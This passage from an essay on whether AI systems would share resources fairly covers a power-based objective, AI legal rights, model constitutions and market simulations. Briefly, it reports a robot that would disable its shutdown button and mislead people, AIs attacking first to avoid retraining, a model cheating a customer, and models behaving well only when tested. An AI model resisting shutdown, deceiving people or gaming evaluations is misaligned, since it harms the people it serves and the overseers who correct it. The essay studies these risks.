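How far companies do this is disputed. Equitable Growth cites industry research which found that people who work longer hours for these apps earn less per hour. The software may be offering less to people who appear to depend on the work, but the difference could also arise because people who drive all day also drive at quiet times. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, told investors in February 2024 that the company could get better at matching trips to drivers according to their preferences and behaviour. Uber denies using a driver's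 individual characteristics or past behaviour to set pay. Even if pay depended only on the trip, a company could still show lower-paying trips first to people who usually accept them, which would have much the same effect.

The wider gaps that Binns and colleagues found among drivers don't show whether the software sets pay individually, either. Drivers work in different places at different hours, so a single pay rule for everyone could widen the gaps if it paid more for some places and hours. To test for individual pay, researchers would need to compare what the software offers different drivers for the same trip at the same moment, and Uber holds those records.

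### Whether training made the difference

Luna and Uber's software both worked for owners who wanted profit, but their workers fared very differently. One explanation is that Anthropic had trained Luna's model on human writing and then trained it to be helpful and considerate, while nobody had trained Uber's pay-setting software to be considerate. In the terms used for the zinc machine, λ was zero for the software. It seems to have been somewhat above zero for Luna, or at least Luna often acted as though it were. Luna also gave up profit, if it could have paid its staff less as easily as the AI manager did with players in Dong and colleagues' Minecraft experiment.

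Training is only one difference between Uber's software and Luna. Uber can measure the effect of a small change in pay across millions of trips and keep whatever works. Luna hired only a few people and never had enough results to learn from. According to Ynetnews, Andon Labs designed its oversight to let Luna show what it could do, without steering Luna's decisions as they were made. Uber would have quickly corrected its software if it had offered to lend drivers money and let them take time off whenever they liked.

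The staff at Andon Market also had protection that didn't depend on Luna. Fortune (2026) reports that they formally work for Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and that the Stockholm café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. Luna therefore couldn't have treated them very badly, whatever its model's tendencies. It had much more freedom to be generous, because it was spending Andon Labs' money and the company had never expected the shop to make money.

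## Giving machines a concern for distribution, and whether the market would choose it

Luna could be generous because Andon Labs was paying. Designers who want a machine to care how resources are divided among people, even when that loses money, can write fairness into its goal, leave the goal alone and penalize unfairness, or train the machine to have a good character in general, but they also need customers who want to buy it.

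### Writing distribution into the goal

Multiplying the zinc machine's reward by a measure of equality, as in the AI Economist, was enough to get Cora fed. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a goal that measures people's power instead of their income, where power means a person's ability to get whatever he or she might want. The machine estimates how well Cora could get each of a wide range of things she might want, without trying to find out what she actually wants.

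For each possible goal, the machine works out C, the person's chance of reaching it, reduced for delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that Cora is certain to reach in two steps has a C of 0.81. Her individual power, measured in bits, is then

I = log₂(sum of C² over all her possible goals).

Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals has log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Squaring C gives more weight to reliability, so four goals with a half chance each add up to only 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits, the same as a single certain goal.

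The machine next combines everyone's power into one number:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …).

The number ξ sets how strongly the machine's objective penalizes inequality. If ξ is 1, a person with one option adds 1 to the sum in brackets, a person with two adds 1/2 and a person with eight adds 1/8. The objective favors a smaller sum. Giving a second option to someone who had only one lowers it by 1/2, while giving a ninth option to someone who had eight lowers it by 1/72.

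Heitzig and Potham prove how far this protects the least powerful. Suppose several people have two options each, and the machine could leave one person with a single option to help k of the others. No gain to those k people, however large, can make up for that loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. The rule therefore protects a person from losing an option to benefit one other person at ξ = 1, and up to 1,023 others at ξ = 10.

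The machine then adds up P over future moments, giving extra weight to times when people would have little power, and lowers the score of plans with uncertain results. It takes higher-scoring actions more often, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one, because the measure may leave out something important about power.

When the machine divides a resource between two people, Heitzig and Potham expect an equal split if the resource gives both people power at the same rate and each extra unit adds about as much as the last, or less. They argue for this without a formal proof, but it's easy to check with the twelve bowls of rice. Suppose each bowl adds one bit to Ada's power or Cora's, but only half a bit to Bram's because of his illness. With ξ at 1, the machine makes

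2^(−a) + 2^(−b/2) + 2^(−c)

as small as it can, where a, b and c are the bowls that Ada, Bram and Cora get. The answer is three and a half bowls for Ada, five for Bram and three and a half for Cora. That is exactly halfway between the priority division (four each) and the equal-outcomes division (three, six and three), and a larger ξ moves it towards equal outcomes. Cora eats as well as Ada although she digs nothing. The machine gets 22.5 kilos of zinc a day instead of 39.

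When food is scarce and people need a minimum amount to do anything, this machine would abandon equal shares, as the output-maximiser did. But it would have no reason to favour the better miner.

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) had already argued for designing machines' motives to protect equality. Hibbard thought societies ended slavery, replaced kings with parliaments and opened schools to everyone partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence. Hume similarly thought that justice depended on people being able to resist one another. Much cleverer machines would end the rough equality in intelligence, but we can choose their motives, while evolution gave us ours. Hibbard wanted machines to pursue everyone's long-term satisfaction with life and attend first to the least happy, as parents give most of their energy to the child who needs it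 most.

A strict version of this rule fails once someone has died. A machine built to raise the lowest level of happiness might kill people it couldn't console, so Hibbard suggests counting the dead at the lowest possible level. But after one death the lowest level can never rise, and a machine designed only to raise that level would have no reason to help anyone. The sum that Heitzig and Potham use avoids this problem. A person the machine can't help adds the same amount whatever it does, so helping everyone else still raises the sum.

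### Cheating the measure

Critics objected that a machine with Hibbard's goal might fill the world with smiling dolls. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would be better than we are at recognising people and their happiness. I don't think this answers the objection. The zinc machine can identify exactly what is unfair without caring about it. Similarly, a machine could recognise that dolls aren't people and still make them if they counted towards its goal.

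The power measure depends on a list of possible goals rather than a count of smiles. If the list treats a thousand shades of paint as a thousand goals, a free choice of paint gives Cora almost ten bits of power. The machine could then rate her as powerful while she went hungry. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a convenient but inaccurate list of goals, or a convenient picture of the world, could lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. So far they have analysed it only in small invented situations.

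They also expect such a robot to resist some corrections. It would usually let people pause it, but would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then lose its help permanently. It might also mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs let more of them get what they want. These behaviors would be dangerous if the designers had chosen the wrong measure.

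The designers also have to choose ξ and decide who counts as a person. At ξ = 10, the machine would not take away one of a man's two options even if a thousand of his neighbours could gain enormously. Some towns would admire that and others would find it absurd. Hibbard wants democratic politics to settle such questions, and hopes that a public movement like the one for consumer safety will demand regulation. That would at least give Cora a vote on the machine's values, though the majority could still choose values that neglected her.

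### Making unfairness expensive

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing the law rather than the machine's goals. Companies now own their AI systems and may switch off or retrain any whose goals differ from the company's. Such an AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and so do people who expect this. In their example, each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

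One proposed remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then sell a vaccine for some computing time, and a court would make both sides keep the bargain. If each side gains 3 from every trade, 1,667 trades give each side 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 either could get by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that it would generally just mean more trades before cooperation became the better choice. But for an AI that isn't patient enough, no number of trades would be enough. Trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if the discount factor δ is above 0.9994 per trade. With daily trades, that is about 0.80 a year, which many agents could meet, but with one trade a year it is 0.9994 a year, which hardly any could.

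Even a secure peace might leave people with a small share of resources. Suppose a war between people and an AI would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could then expect 40% from fighting, so Salib and Goldstein point out that both would prefer a peaceful deal that gave them more. But if the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% from war and people could expect 8%. A peaceful deal might then leave people anything from 8% to 28%, and these figures don't cover how people would divide their share among themselves.

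Contract law protects people who have something to sell to an AI, such as computing time or repairs, but it doesn't give Cora anything to sell. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Its authors replied that this depends largely on whether people can keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. That answer applies to people who work, so it doesn't cover Cora.

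Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* accepts that AI rights would transfer wealth from people to AIs, but argues that faster growth would eventually make up for it. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent things, and the essay cites an estimate that ending serfdom raised Russia's output by nearly 18%. Even if free AIs consumed half of all output, people would have more once the economy was over twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If growth were 5% a year instead of 3%, that would take about thirty-six years. Cora may not have that long, and a larger economy wouldn't feed her unless somebody gave her a share of it.

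Windfall Trust leaves that to taxes, on rich people and rich AIs alike. The town would then tax the AI as Olson's stationary bandit taxes a farmer. A moderate tax could pay for Cora's dinners, but whether it did would depend on the consciences of the taxpayers and voters, or on Cora's own vote.

The law could also require the machine to feed Cora. Salib and Goldstein observe that rights make penalties possible, because an AI that owns nothing has nothing to lose. Suppose the law says Cora must have four bowls a day. The machine would lose 12 kilos of zinc, because it would get 27 kilos from the remaining eight bowls instead of 39 from all twelve. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the machine will obey only if the fine is more than 24 kilos a day. It would also serve the cheapest thing the law counted as a bowl of rice, so lawmakers would have to think of nearly everything a kind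 cook would do without instructions.

The duties that Salib and Goldstein propose concern AIs' power rather than how resources are distributed. An AI would have to let people oversee any improvements to its abilities. It couldn't invest in weapons or political influence, and the law might forbid it to get better at jobs where people still had an advantage. Fines would depend on how much an offence helped the AI escape human control, even if the offence hadn't yet harmed anyone.

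All this works only while somebody can enforce it. Thompson's government, too, could make an AI pay for zinc only if punishing theft was worth the effort. Salib and Goldstein think that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it lost every reason to cooperate, since even an easy war destroys resources and ends trade. They accept that an AI could become that powerful, perhaps by using wealth its rights had let it build up. Cora would probably lose her protection long before the machine was strong enough to defeat everyone. It could stop feeding her as soon as the town was unwilling to fight over one old woman.

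### Training a good character

A machine that cared about Cora would keep feeding her even after it became too powerful for the inspectors to control. AI companies mostly try to instil such concern through training rather than write a formula for it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, says that the company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. It lists fairness, equality and the protection of vulnerable people among many things for the model to weigh, without specifying how much each should count. A model trained on it might give the three people four bowls each or give Bram six, and could defend either choice.

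The document is much more definite about power. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have needed in the past, and to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, take power illegitimately. If training achieved this, even a robot army might refuse to fire on a crowd. The document tells Claude to judge legitimacy by considering whether those seeking power are using a fair process, can be held to account and are acting openly. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things it forbids absolutely.

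OpenAI's *Model Spec* asks its models to treat similar cases alike and ignore irrelevant differences. The zinc machine can meet that standard, since it gives the same dinner to any two miners who would dig the same amount after eating it. The standard helps Cora only if someone adds that her inability to dig is irrelevant to whether she should eat. In September 2025, OpenAI also added principles that people should stay in control of AI and that nobody may use its models to undermine human autonomy or weaken people's participation in civic life.

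Both documents therefore set firmer limits on who may take power than on how people should share what they have. This may be sensible, because people disagree less about coups than about taxes. But a society can become very unequal without a coup. A company that cuts its drivers' pay by a few pence a trip isn't seizing power illegitimately, and a model that helped it do so wouldn't break either document's clearest rules.

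Training a model to have good character can also fail. The models in Reblitz-Richardson's tests often acted against their own moral judgements under pressure, and Claude Opus 4.6 cheated a customer when told to do whatever it took. Critics can read a written goal, but character is harder to inspect, and a small number of employees at a few companies decide what good character is. A model might also learn to show good character mainly when it recognises a test, which would satisfy the training without achieving its aim.

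### A market for selfish machines

*Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2022) used a simulation to study which of these machines people would adopt if engineers could build any of them reliably. In the simulation, 500 people met in random pairs. At each meeting, both chose among four actions, and a new payoff table determined what each gained or lost. On average, the payoffs created some new wealth. Unaided people saw only approximate payoffs, while people with an AI let it choose for them using the exact figures. People tended to copy those who were richer, but an AI cost 37 units of wealth, a quarter of what the average person would have had without AI in the world.

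Fernandes and colleagues compared four kinds of AI. One reasoned about the game as a person would, but without misreading the table. A selfish one predicted what an unaided person would do and chose the action that was best for its owner. A utilitarian one chose the action with the highest total for both players. The last, which they call Human Conscious, tracked whether unaided people had done worse against it than they would have against another person. If they hadn't, it looked for an action that benefited its owner. If they had, it looked for one that benefited the person it was facing. In either case, if several actions qualified, it preferred the one with the highest total.

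The table shows where the simulation settled.

| AI on offer | People who use it | Users' average wealth | Other people's average wealth | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 149 | 17 |
| All four kinds | 54%, all selfish | 370 | −104 | 88 |
| Human-like reasoning only | 60% | 229 | 38 | 38 |
| Selfish only | 25% | 510 | 31 | 70 |
| Human Conscious only | 40% | 168 | 172 | 15 |
| Utilitarian only | 0% | – | 149 | 17 |

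When people could choose freely, selfish AI drove out the other kinds. It made its users rich almost entirely at other people's expense, since the population's average wealth was about 152, hardly more than without AI. Nearly half of people never got an AI because they had become too poor to pay for one. If everyone had used the utilitarian kind, everyone would have been much better off, with an average wealth of 378 and a Gini coefficient of 8. But anyone who gave it up could exploit those who kept it, so it never spread.

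Human Conscious AI left both users and other people better off than they would be without AI, but only when no other kind of AI was available. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that it would need regulation to succeed. Even with no other kind available, it stopped spreading at 40%, by which point its users were slightly poorer than everyone else and nobody had a reason to join them. It also protects people only on average. Because it keeps a single total for everyone it meets, it could take five units from Cora and give five to Ada without changing that total.

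When AI was free, everyone adopted one, but 89% chose the selfish kind, and average wealth stayed at about 150. The Gini coefficient fell to 14 because people with equally good machines could no longer exploit one another. But Fernandes and colleagues show in a second model that equal machines can still widen the gap between groups that cooperate only with their own members. If one group is three quarters of the population, people make mistakes in a tenth of their choices, and AI halves those mistakes, then members of the majority gain two thirds more from the AI than members of the minority.

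Real assistants may differ in quality as well. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early evidence that more capable AI agents negotiate better deals for their users. Since agents can bargain far more often than people, small advantages could add up quickly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions as one way to allocate resources fairly, but an auction favours whoever can bid the most unless people start with similar budgets.

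The simulation disadvantages considerate machines in one respect, because its people meet at random and have to deal with whoever they meet. In Gauthier's town, traders could recognise cheats and refuse to deal with them, so being trustworthy was to their advantage. Fernandes and colleagues similarly suggest that considerate AI might spread if its users earned a good reputation or dealt mostly with one another. A shop that wants its customers to come back might therefore choose a considerate machine, while a mine that has the only jobs in town has much less reason to.

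### Cars that would sacrifice their owners

Surveys about self-driving cars suggest that real buyers may be like the simulated ones. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan questioned 1,928 people for *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car, the median was 19 for one that might sacrifice them and a relative, and 50 for one that would protect them.

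Fernandes and colleagues propose regulation as the answer, but that was unpopular too. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a law requiring it to sacrifice its passengers to save more people, and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues worried that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented, because people would keep driving themselves in more dangerous cars.

Later research makes it less clear what people would want a law to say. For *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories on whom a self-driving car should spare. People generally preferred to save more people and younger people. They also tended to spare people of higher status, and this preference was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. A machine trained on local opinion might therefore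 favor high-status people most in the most unequal countries. But the experiment made people choose between victims, and when Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray also let people say that the car should treat everyone equally, in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), most did.

People may also be fairer when they choose a rule in advance. Fernandes and colleagues cite experiments in which people who programmed a machine to act for them behaved more fairly than people who acted in person. Similarly, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019) that people were more willing to accept self-driving cars that saved the most lives after imagining that they didn't know which person in the dilemma they would be. A company might get assistants that treat others more kindly if it asked customers to set their assistants'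 values before any particular deal rather than during one.

Cars are an extreme case, since few people would die for strangers in order to own a better car. The danger is also remote, whereas a fair zinc machine would produce less every day. A mine owner who replaced the output-maximiser with a machine that gave everybody four bowls would lose 15 of 39 kilos of zinc, and a rival who kept the output-maximiser could sell zinc for less. The choice would look different if the townspeople owned the machine together, because Cora would then be one of the buyers.
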